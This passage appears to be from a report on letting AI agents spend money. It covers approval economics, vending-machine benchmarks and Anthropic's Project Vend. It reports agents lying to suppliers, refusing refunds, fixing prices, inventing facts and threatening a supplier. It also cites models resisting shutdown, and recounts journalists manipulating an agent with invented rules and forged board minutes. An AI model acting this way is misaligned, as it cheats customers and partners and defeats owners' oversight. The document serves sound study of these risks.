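Frequent interruptions can also make the checks worse. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests may start approving them by rule of thumb. If the share of bad purchases that the owner catches falls from 80% to 20%, the break-even loss for an immediate check rises from $62.50 to $250. Reviewing routine orders also leaves less attention for risky ones, so *Minimal Oversight* (2026) recommends concentrating review where it improves quality most.

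Larger purchases have the opposite effect. If a longer task means a bigger fair and a $36,000 stand, a check saves $576 on average, and few owners would skip the check to avoid a night's delay. The model therefore predicts that people will stop approving each purchase in long tasks made up of many small orders, but keep approving large orders.

Greater reliability could matter more than task length. If the share of bad purchases fell from 2% to 0.2%, the break-even loss with an overnight wait would rise to $13,125, and none of the six payments would be worth delaying. But owners act on the error rate they believe, which may differ from the true one. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes a version of its model in which a worker relies on a subjective estimate of the AI's success rate, while the quality of the work depends on the true rate. An owner who thinks 0.5% of purchases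 are bad, when 2% are, will skip approval for anything under $250 instead of anything under $62.50.

### Repeated errors and spending caps

The formula treats each purchase as a separate risk, but one mistake can affect many payments. An agent that signs up for the wrong badge-scanning app and renews it for a year loses $480, so a check at the start saves $7.68 on average. The first payment to a new supplier is therefore worth checking even when the amount is trivial.

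Suppose instead that the agent places 200 orders of $40 each. If errors are independent, the firm will lose about $160 on average and almost never more than $400. Now suppose there is a 2% chance that the agent has misread the price list, which would make all 200 orders bad. The average loss is still $160, but the firm loses either nothing or $8,000. Checking the first order is worth $128 on average. Checking the other 199 adds little, because an owner who missed the mistake once will probably miss it again.

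Errors can also spread from one purchase to the next, as when an agent books too little floor space and then rents furniture to fit it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a conceptual model of this, which it does not estimate from data. Let r be the cost of reviewing an action, h the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β the strength with which errors spread. When h is below r, the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is

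a = (r − h) / (2βh)

provided that this lies between 0 and 1. In the paper's example of a low-stakes agent, harm is about a third of the review cost and the best share is 78%. A person should then review roughly one action in five, even though no single review would pay for itself if errors didn't spread.

Mistakes may also cluster in time. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of coding agents and benchmark runs. Models predicted failures better when they included a temporary rise in risk after each incident than when they ignored past incidents. The analysis is exploratory and doesn't cover purchases, but it suggests that an owner who finds one bad order should go back to checking small orders for a while.

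With a spending cap of $500 between reviews, the agent with 200 orders to place could make only 12 before stopping. The owner would check its purchases 16 times instead of 200, and an undetected misreading would cost $480 by the first review. The cap has to apply to total spending, because a limit of $62.50 per purchase would let all 200 orders through, and an attacker who had planted instructions for the agent could keep every payment just below it.

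*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes a "delegation envelope", a broader form of mandate that can cover any kind of action. In one of the paper's examples, an agent may place a hold on an airfare but not buy the ticket. The hold secures the price while the owner sleeps, so the owner loses little by deciding later.

For very fast transactions, limits set in advance may be the only practical control. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, also from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that people often won't be able to supervise agents in real time, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. They cite as a warning the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden market collapse.

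Hadfield and Koh point out that many firms may run copies of the same agent, so its mistakes don't cancel out across the economy. One owner's spending cap does little against that danger, and an owner who considers only the firm's own losses will check the agent less than would be best for everyone else. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes mandatory verification for financial transactions, partly because agents that compete on price and speed have a reason to skip expensive checks.

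### Hidden action and incomplete instructions

Approval works only if the principal can tell a good purchase from a bad one. Principal-agent theory deals with cases in which the principal can't, because the agent knows more or wants something different. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the theory to AI. In its model, the client can't see the agent's ability or effort, only a result that depends partly on luck. An owner who approves a $1,900 furniture order likewise can't tell from the basket whether the agent compared ten suppliers or took the first one.

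Employees hide a lack of effort because most people dislike work, but software has no such dislike. Hadfield and Koh note that developers could in principle design agents that don't shirk. The company behind an agent may still have its own interests. Zhang and colleagues observe that a company charging by the amount of text has a reason to make its agents long-winded.

Incomplete instructions are the harder problem for AI. No employment contract covers every situation, and employees fill the gaps with shared norms. Hadfield and Koh compare this with training, where developers can't specify a reward for every case and so can't be sure what the finished agent is optimising. The owner's instructions have gaps too. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish preferences that the owner fails to express from those that the agent misunderstands.

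Both problems grow with the number of things that matter. Someone selling a house cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of features, and Shahidi and colleagues expect this difference to be a key predictor of where people adopt agents. The number of things that matter also affects the value of approval. An ordinary program can check a delivery date, but only the owner knows that the firm's best customer always comes in by the north entrance. A human reviewer catches the most mistakes when the instructions left the most unsaid, as they often do in long, open-ended tasks.

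### Formal and real authority

A person who approves an agent's purchases without checking them keeps the right to decide but loses control of what the agent buys. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call that right "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority".

In their model, a principal and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The principal succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. The best project for the principal is worth B, and the subordinate's favourite is worth αB to the principal on average, where α measures how closely their interests agree. The principal's expected payoff is

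E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of becoming informed

An informed principal picks the best project, while an uninformed one accepts the agent's proposal because picking blindly could be much worse. Suppose that the best furniture order is worth $500 to the principal, that the agent always has a proposal, and that α is 0.9. Accepting the proposal then brings in 0.9 × $500 = $450 on average, so the principal should study the options only if that costs less than $50. If it costs more, approving without looking is rational.

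Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates gain real authority when the principal is overloaded or has to decide quickly. These conditions correspond to the interruptions and waiting in the approval model. A long task can therefore shift real authority to the agent even if no one changes a payment setting. Usage records are needed to measure how often users approve purchases without looking.

The same paper describes an intermediate arrangement, "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the principal can step in afterwards at a cost. It suits purchases that are cheap to reverse but expensive to delay. The owner could review refundable hotel bookings once a week, but would need to check the banners before printing starts.

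One of the theory's main reasons for delegating is that employees put more effort into finding good projects when they know the boss can't overrule them. Software agents don't need this incentive, so the case for letting them pay unsupervised has to rest on the time and attention this saves.

The human reviewer's motivation still matters. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to a firm in which an employee and an AI both evaluate the options. The better the AI is, the less effort the employee makes. In their simplest version, if the AI identifies the best option 90% of the time and has the final say, the employee is informed only 10% of the time. Giving the employee the final say raises this to 55% if they value the AI's choice half as much as their own. An office manager who is equally happy with whatever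 the agent picks would be informed 10% of the time either way. More reliable agents may thus weaken approval both by leaving fewer mistakes to find and by making reviewers look less hard for them.

### Pay, reputation and dismissal

Employers who can't watch their staff closely can reward good results, give or withhold a reference, and dismiss people who do badly. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that the usual tools of incentive design, monitoring and enforcement have no simple counterparts for AI agents.

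Pay doesn't motivate agents because, as Shahidi and colleagues put it, they derive no utility from money. A bonus for finding cheap furniture would go to the company that runs the agent and might influence how that company trains the next version. Reputation also acts mainly on the company. Zhang and colleagues expect it to remain a strong incentive because clients will pay more for agents with good records. Hadfield and Koh caution that agents might erase or falsify their records unless someone builds reliable systems for keeping them.

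The threat of dismissal doesn't deter software that doesn't care whether it continues to run. If it did care, the threat might lead it to resist being shut down, as models did in tests that Hadfield and Koh cite. An owner can still replace a bad agent with a better one, though this achieves little if both use the same underlying model.

A good record is still useful as evidence. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes "graduated authority", under which agents that have not earned trust work under value caps and mandatory oversight, while those with strong reputations work with little intervention. Extra freedom is partly a reward for a human employee, but for software the justification is statistical, since several hundred correct orders suggest a low error rate. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could inflate its record by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. Even if it doesn't, 300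 correct $40 orders are weak evidence that it will handle a $3,600 order correctly.

The best tools for controlling software agents are limits set in advance and rules that make a person or company pay for losses. Who is liable depends on law and contracts.

### Objections

Approval may become so quick and easy that people never need to give it up. A fingerprint scan takes a few seconds, and a good summary could make each decision easier. This is a serious objection where the owner is present and a short summary contains everything relevant, which is true of much everyday shopping. But a quick tap can miss bad purchases that a careful look would catch. Suppose 2% of purchases are bad. If a tap takes 10 cents' worth of the owner's time and catches 10% of them, the break-even loss is $50, not much lower than the $62.50 for a careful look that takes $1 worth of time and catches 80%. Quick approval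 also doesn't help when the owner is asleep.

A second agent could check purchases, as a supervisor agent did in Anthropic's Project Vend. If it costs two cents, adds no delay and catches 40% of bad purchases, it is worth using on anything that could lose more than $2.50. It also makes human approval less valuable, so people would give up control sooner, although purchases would still be checked. With 1.2% of purchases still bad after the agent's check, waiting overnight for a person's approval is worthwhile only when the possible loss exceeds about $2,190, up from $1,312.50. Of the six trade-fair payments, only the one for floor space is still worth delaying.

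The 40% figure may also be optimistic. Agents built on the same model may share blind spots, and Tomašev and colleagues list attacks that plant instructions for the checking agent. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which the final decision should go to whoever corrects the most errors for each new one they introduce. They think this is probably still a person, but don't consider it inevitable. They also cite a fact-checking experiment in which letting the AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough worked almost as well as the best possible arrangement.

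These arguments don't require agents to own money. An agent saves just as much time and attention when it spends from the firm's account under a mandate. Hadfield and Koh discuss giving agents legal personhood and assets that a court could seize, but as one of two possible routes to accountability. The other is to register each agent to a person or company that answers for it.

Even the special currencies in *Virtual Agent Economies* mostly serve users. In one scenario, two agents want the same holiday accommodation, and one gives way in return for a payment it can later spend on something that matters more to its user. Tomašev and colleagues add that higher bids may need extra approval.

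Giving an agent a stake of its own could even make it a worse buyer. *Governing AI Agents* cites the argument that an agent programmed to care about its own resources would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to manage. For example, an agent that had to pay for its own computing would have a reason to stop comparing furniture suppliers early.

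## Simulated businesses and markets run by agents

The case for requiring human approval of an agent's purchases depends on how often the agent chooses badly, which METR's software tasks hardly measure. Researchers have therefore given agents play money and had them run shops, buy goods and set prices. The agents usually make these decisions without anyone's approval, so the experiments can test how well agents handle financial authority but not whether real owners would grant it.

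### A vending machine with $500

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a benchmark by the AI testing company Andon Labs, gives an agent one simulated vending machine to run. Each step of the job is easy by design, because the benchmark tests whether agents can keep doing such steps for months. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It finds products and wholesalers through a search engine and orders by e-mail. A sub-agent, a second program that stands in for a worker on site, stocks the machine, collects the cash and sets prices as instructed.

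The wholesalers and customers are simulated. When the agent e-mails a wholesaler, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the reply, using real information about that company. A formula determines what customers buy. It starts from a normal price and a normal day's sales for each product, lowers sales if the price is too high, and adjusts for the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety on offer.

A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and stopped early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth at the end, counting cash and unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model ran five times. For comparison, one person who didn't know the game played for five hours and got through 67 simulated days.

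| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most on average, but only three of its five runs made a profit, and in the worst one it sold nothing. Even in its best run, the agent ordered more goods when the machine ran low instead of using those already in storage. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more than $500 in cash.

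Breakdowns typically began when the agent told the sub-agent to stock the machine on the morning of the supplier's confirmed arrival date and the goods weren't there yet, where a person could have waited for the delivery. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and reported the charge to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, accused a supplier of not sending goods that had arrived, and demanded $30,926.50 within one second. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing its tool requests as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

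Forgetting does not seem to explain why the agents stopped making sales. They could see only the last 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of their own history, but Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after this memory had filled up. Across nine models, the date the memory filled was almost unrelated to the date sales stopped, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. This pattern fits Ord's suggestion that agents recover badly from earlier mistakes.

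These failures cost little in the game because an agent that has stopped ordering loses only $2 a day. In the run that ended with a report to the FBI, the agent still had $476. A real business might also have lost its supplier.

Backlund and Petersson also varied the fee, using GPT-4o mini. The model's sales didn't rise when the fee was removed, because it tended to let days pass without doing anything. With a fee of $5, every run ended within 100 days. An own-account agent that paid for its own computing would face similar pressure, though five runs per setting are too few to show how it would respond.

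### Higher scores without the late collapse

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 and the $2 fee but lasts a simulated year and scores only the money in the bank at the end. It is also harder because some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries run late, trusted wholesalers go out of business, and customers demand refunds.

The best models no longer perform much worse late in the run. Andon Labs observes that they use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. Futurism reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged just under $5,500 and Claude Opus 4.6 just over $8,000. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. A straight line fitted to the successive records rises by $822 a month.

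Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year. Andon Labs calculated this figure without having a person play the game, so it is a less solid comparison than the $844 in the original test. If the estimate is about right, GPT-6 Astra makes a quarter of what that strategy could.

The agents don't pay for their own computing. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the computing cost of a simulated year at $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428 in the game. Both would still have made a large profit in the game after paying these bills.

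Profit doesn't closely follow general ability. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first in the first round of Epoch AI's test based on its own staff's work, but on Vending-Bench 2 Fable 5.1 averaged $5,422, about a third of Astra's balance. Claude Opus 4.8 also earned less than the older Opus 4.7. In a talk called *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) linked that drop to Anthropic's removal of a training component meant to develop business skills. If Petersson is right, an agent's skill at buying and selling depends partly on what its developer chooses to train, and a model that can finish longer tasks may be a worse trader than the one it replaces.

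### Lies and unpaid refunds

*AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, points out that a final balance shows little about why an agent succeeded. Andon Labs therefore also reads the agents' reasoning and e-mails. It has found agents lying, withholding refunds and fixing prices, although it hadn't told them to.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in view when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately. In one such case, Claude Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 per soda when it was paying $1.35. It had asked its own supplier for the $1.00 price but hadn't got it. The competing supplier matched the false price. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund, changed its mind several times about sending it, and then moved on to planning the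 next day's delivery.

| Model | Average balance | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lies to suppliers; keeps goods that nobody charged it for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lies to suppliers and rivals; hides duplicate shipments; refuses most refunds |
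| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lies to suppliers; refuses refunds; considered and rejected collusion about thirty times |

GPT-6 Astra earned the most of any model on Vending-Bench without lying, so dishonesty is evidently not necessary for a high score. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by Opus 4.8 along with lower earnings, which on its own might suggest that honesty makes agents earn less.

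The instructions probably encourage misconduct by telling the agent that only its bank balance counts. A real owner would also want to keep suppliers and stay out of court, but might not think to write this down. The owner in Suleyman's example, who asks only for $1 million, gives much the same instruction as Andon Labs.

*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by agents, many of which went bankrupt. It found that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent uses, and that the tools available to agents in trouble often led to harmful choices, such as activity on the dark web. A spending cap doesn't stop an agent from trying to recover its losses.

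### Price-fixing with and without an agreement

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can e-mail each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game that included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, which wrote to each other under pseudonyms. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed (Reece, 2026, quoting TechCrunch).

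A simple example shows why both the agreement and the betrayal are tempting. Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day, always from the cheapest machine, and the three machines share sales equally when their prices are equal. If all three charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes $65. If one of them cuts its price to $2.14, it sells all 300 and makes $192, until the others respond. GPT-5.6 Sol deceived its rivals, but customers paid a cent less per bottle than they would have under the cartel.

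How often agents form cartels varies greatly between models. In other business simulations by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4, according to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Opus 5 took part in cartels in all six of its arena games and Opus 5.5 in none of its four. The two models faced different rivals, and a cartel needs partners, but Opus 5.5's reasoning shows that it rejected collusion on its own. An owner therefore can't assume that an agent will behave the same way after an upgrade.

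Sellers can also keep prices high without any agreement, if each expects a price cut to provoke the others into cutting theirs. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it doesn't require a language model. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Programs that learned independently could end up charging more than the competitive price without communicating, although the outcome depended on the timing of their moves and on what they could observe about each other.

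Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer studied collusion by language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). According to *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), earlier work had found that such agents could collude at consumers' expense in markets with few sellers, without instructions to do so or a direct way to communicate. This is arguably more worrying than the cartels in the arena, where the agents' e-mails are evidence of a deal. If two shops independently tell their agents to maximise profit and prices rise, neither owner intended to collude and there is no agreement for an investigator to find.

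*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* extended this research to markets with several goods, where each firm chooses how much of each good to sell and total supply determines the prices. Agents with a lasting memory came to divide the market by specialising in different goods, even when they couldn't communicate directly. If the garden-tool firm and a competitor both used agents to plan their product ranges, one might gradually drop spades while the other dropped rakes. The owners could mistake this for sensible specialisation, and customers would have fewer sellers to choose from.

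### How shopping agents choose

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent buying for someone can recognise a good product among many. In a mock online shop, the agent saw eight products from one category, in two rows of four, and had to choose one for a typical person. The study covered eight categories, ranging from toothpaste to washing machines, with listings taken from Amazon.

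Some tests had only one right answer. When the agents had to keep to a budget or choose a given colour or brand, the newest models tested almost never failed. The agents were less reliable at spotting a slightly better offer without being told to look for one. When one of several otherwise identical products was 1% cheaper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o 25%. The newer GPT-4.1 still failed in about 9% of cases with a small price difference. A 10% discount greatly reduced the errors.

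Missing a 1% discount on the $1,900 furniture order for the trade fair would cost $19, and at a failure rate of 9% the average loss would be $1.71. If shopping agents made no other kind of error, an owner would have little reason to wait overnight to approve the order.

The product's position on the page had a much larger effect. Allouah and colleagues varied position, price, ratings, number of reviews and labels at random over 500 trials per category, and fitted a standard model of choice:

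P(j) = e^(U_j) / (e^(U_1) + … + e^(U_8))

P(j) is the chance that the agent picks product j, and U_j is a score that adds up the effects of the product's features and position. If eight products were equally good, an unbiased agent would pick each position 12.5% of the time. The estimated position effects imply very different chances.

| Model | Most favoured position | Chance | Least favoured position | Chance |
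|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, any column but the first | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference. Strong position effects also remained when the agents received a plain ranked list of product data instead of a web page, so having shops send product data directly to agents probably won't remove these effects. A buyer's own software could shuffle the list several times and accept a product only if the agent keeps choosing it.

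The agents responded to prices, ratings and reviews in the expected direction, but to very different degrees. They avoided products marked as sponsored and favoured those the shop labelled "Overall Pick". Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands never sold. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row.

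An agent with a mandate to buy office supplies within a limit may switch suppliers overnight because the developer updated the model, even though the owner's instruction, the prices and the products have not changed. Every purchase would still comply with the mandate, so a check on amounts and approved merchants would not detect the change.

All the models in this experiment are now more than a year old, and newer ones may choose better. Error rates on the tests with one right answer fell from one model generation to the next. Position bias is harder to predict, since Google's update changed the direction of the bias without removing it.

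### Agents on both sides of a sale

Sellers can use agents too. Allouah and colleagues gave a seller's agent data on competitors' sales and asked it to rewrite a product description. One rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. *Institutional AI* describes a 2026 study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers each learned to exploit shopping agents' biases. The platforms and sellers had no agreement with each other, but their strategies were complementary and harmed consumers.

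*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger simulation, built at Microsoft, in which customers and businesses both have agents. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. It searches for businesses, questions their agents, receives offers and pays. Because the customers and businesses are invented, the researchers can calculate how well each purchase suits the customer.

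The best models came close to the optimal result for customers, but only when search worked ideally. Results got much worse as the market grew. All the models also strongly tended to take the first offer they received, which gave quick replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers.

Such an agent would be a poor buyer for the trade fair, because a furniture supplier with an automated sales agent can send an offer within seconds, while a better and cheaper supplier may take hours to send a quote. A rule in ordinary software that requires three quotes before the agent can pay would probably help more than asking the owner to approve the one order the agent has chosen.

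*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) leaves out the search and has one buyer's agent haggle with one seller's agent over the price of real consumer products. Slow suppliers do not matter in that setup, but any weakness in bargaining directly costs the principal money. Opus 5.5's invented soda price suggests one such weakness, because the supplier, also played by a language model, accepted the quote with no way to verify it. A business whose sales agent can grant discounts needs a minimum price that the agent cannot go below, whatever a customer tells it.

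Product descriptions can carry prompt injections as well as legitimate persuasive advertising. Bansal and colleagues tested how well agents resist manipulation and found weaknesses across models.

A second model can provide some protection. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, the shopping agent's instructions encourage it to buy and state that the user doesn't want to be interrupted unless it is truly necessary. The paper also tests a cheaper model that receives only the shopper's stated concern and the product information, and judges whether they justify a purchase. If they don't, the software lets the agent do no more than ask for confirmation. The agent's instructions can't affect the second model because it never receives them, but text planted in the product information could still reach it.

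### Scripted suppliers and suspicious models

Simulated suppliers and customers are easier to deal with than real ones. A simulated wholesaler doesn't call a competitor to check a quote or refuse to serve a customer who lied to it before. Vending-Bench's customers follow a formula that a capable agent can work out. Allouah and colleagues' shop has no separate product pages, and the test ends when the agent chooses a product, so it doesn't measure whether the buyer is satisfied later. Good results in these simulations are weak evidence that an agent would do well with real suppliers.

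The simulations also have no courts, so neither the agent nor its owner is fined when the agent fixes prices or withholds a refund. In a real business, the threat of a fine would give the owner a reason to read the agent's e-mails, forbid certain tactics or choose a different model. The rate of misconduct in a simulation therefore shows how often an agent may misbehave when nobody intervenes, and the rate in real businesses could be lower because owners do.

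Models may also notice that they are in a test. Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Petersson doubts whether such behaviour reveals how the model would treat a real customer. Tests could overstate or understate misconduct, since a model that suspects a test might cheat because nobody can be hurt or behave well because someone may be watching.

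More realistic simulations might help. Petersson proposes copying a situation from a real business into a simulation, so that researchers can repeat it with different models and the models see fewer signs that they are being tested. Andon Labs tried this with a song request that one of its AI-run radio stations had received, replaying it 25 times. Replaying real invoices and supplier e-mails in the same way would test a purchasing agent better than using invented ones.

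Other experiments use real money. Anthropic describes its real shop, Project Vend, as a logical next step after Vending-Bench. Andon Labs now also has agents start their own real businesses. Eight of the businesses listed on its *Make Me a Million-Bench* had lost between $18 and $503 each.

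## Trials in which agents traded with real money

Since 2025, AI companies and newsrooms have put agents in charge of real shops, bank accounts and second-hand goods to find out how they cope with real customers, who haggle, lie and sometimes forge documents. Some agents needed a person's consent for every purchase, while others could spend their whole budget without asking. Most budgets were smaller than the $8,000 for the trade-fair stand.

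### A shop that sold tungsten at a loss

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the best-documented trial, a shop in the company's San Francisco office. Andon Labs and Anthropic opened it in spring 2025 with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler, and its staff restocked the fridge.

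The shop lost money, and most of the mistakes that Anthropic reports were in pricing rather than purchasing. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, others soon wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Claudius also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up 99% of its customers, as one of them pointed out. It then announced that it would abolish discount codes, but offered them again within days. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius passed up the profit and replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

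None of these tasks was long. Looking up the price of a metal cube takes a person a few minutes, well within METR's 80% time horizon for this model. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to give customers whatever they asked for, a weakness that a time horizon doesn't measure.

Claudius also invented facts. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. On 31 March it described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and when a real employee objected, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

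### Procedures, cost data and a supervisor

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools. It could see what it had paid for each item in stock, keep records of customers and orders, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it research costs and delivery times before answering a request. The business expanded to New York and London.

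Loss-making weeks became rare. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Anthropic's chart shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and a profit every week from October. It is hard to tell which change caused the improvement, because Anthropic altered the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months. Anthropic thinks the procedures were among the most important changes. They led to higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, which would have helped profits even if the agent had stayed the same.

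The change most relevant to approval was the addition of a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. It set sales targets and ruled on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour granted these requests about eight times as often as it refused them, and it refused more than a hundred. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole sale, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Seymour.

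In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Seymour had formal authority over these favours, but Claudius largely kept the real authority. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. On some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Showing Claudius what each item had cost seems a better safeguard than a supervisor of this kind, though Anthropic didn't test the two separately.

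Giving an agent a narrower job worked better. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise so that Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. Many of Clothius's products made a decent profit, including some tungsten cubes after Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them, but its branded hats sold at a loss.

### An onion contract and a $10 wage

An engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the two sides would settle the difference between the market price and 65 cents. The shop would owe the engineer $60 if onions cost 80 cents a pound by then, and the engineer would owe the shop $60 if they cost 50 cents.

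Both agents were ready to go ahead with the contract until another employee told them that onion futures are illegal in the United States, which banned them in 1958. Seymour then cancelled the plan. Even if the contract had been legal, the shop would have been betting on the price of onions without charging for the risk. Almost any spending cap would have allowed the contract, because the sum was small and the mistake was in the kind of commitment. Seymour's supervision didn't make the mistake less likely, because Seymour wrote the terms.

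Claudius showed similarly poor judgement when an employee reported shoplifting. It proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone, Claudius replied that the chief executive would have to approve the hire anyway.

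Claudius couldn't pay for anything by itself, even in the second phase. Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that the agent always had to check with a person before a purchase. On the ladder of authority, Claudius was therefore only preparing purchases, though it was fairly free to set prices and make promises. Human approval covered spending, but the shop lost much of its money by charging too little, and a person who approves an order for metal cubes can't know what the agent will later charge for them. Anthropic's staff also wanted to observe mistakes, so they had less reason than an ordinary owner to prevent them.

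### Journalists and an $80 limit

In November 2025 Anthropic let the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom try to break the system. This time the agent's mandate gave it a starting balance of $1,000 and let it make individual purchases of up to $80 by itself, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. The columnist Joanna Stern stocked the machine and wrote about the three-week trial in an article that To Vima republished.

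The first version, again running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, kept to its rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. After more than 140 messages, one persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. Another made up a company rule against charging, and Claudius set every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. It was soon more than $1,000 in debt, although Stern's team later returned the PlayStation.

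An $80 cap on each purchase does not prevent an agent from setting its own prices to zero. The cap should have blocked the order for the PlayStation, which costs several times as much, so presumably either a person allowed the order or the cap failed.

After a week, Anthropic brought in Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. The new pair turned down discounts and special requests until a reporter produced a forged company charter and forged board minutes, which suspended Seymour's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed the news on, Seymour eventually accepted it, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long message history had made it easier for the agent to lose track of its goals. Logan Graham of Anthropic also said that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic offers users.

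By mid-2026 a similar agent was harder to fool. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference. One sent a forged letter on hotel letterhead to support a request, and Vendo rejected it. However, requests for illegal goods are easier to refuse than requests for free snacks, and the test doesn't show whether Vendo would have resisted 140 messages from one determined reporter. Vendo also lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

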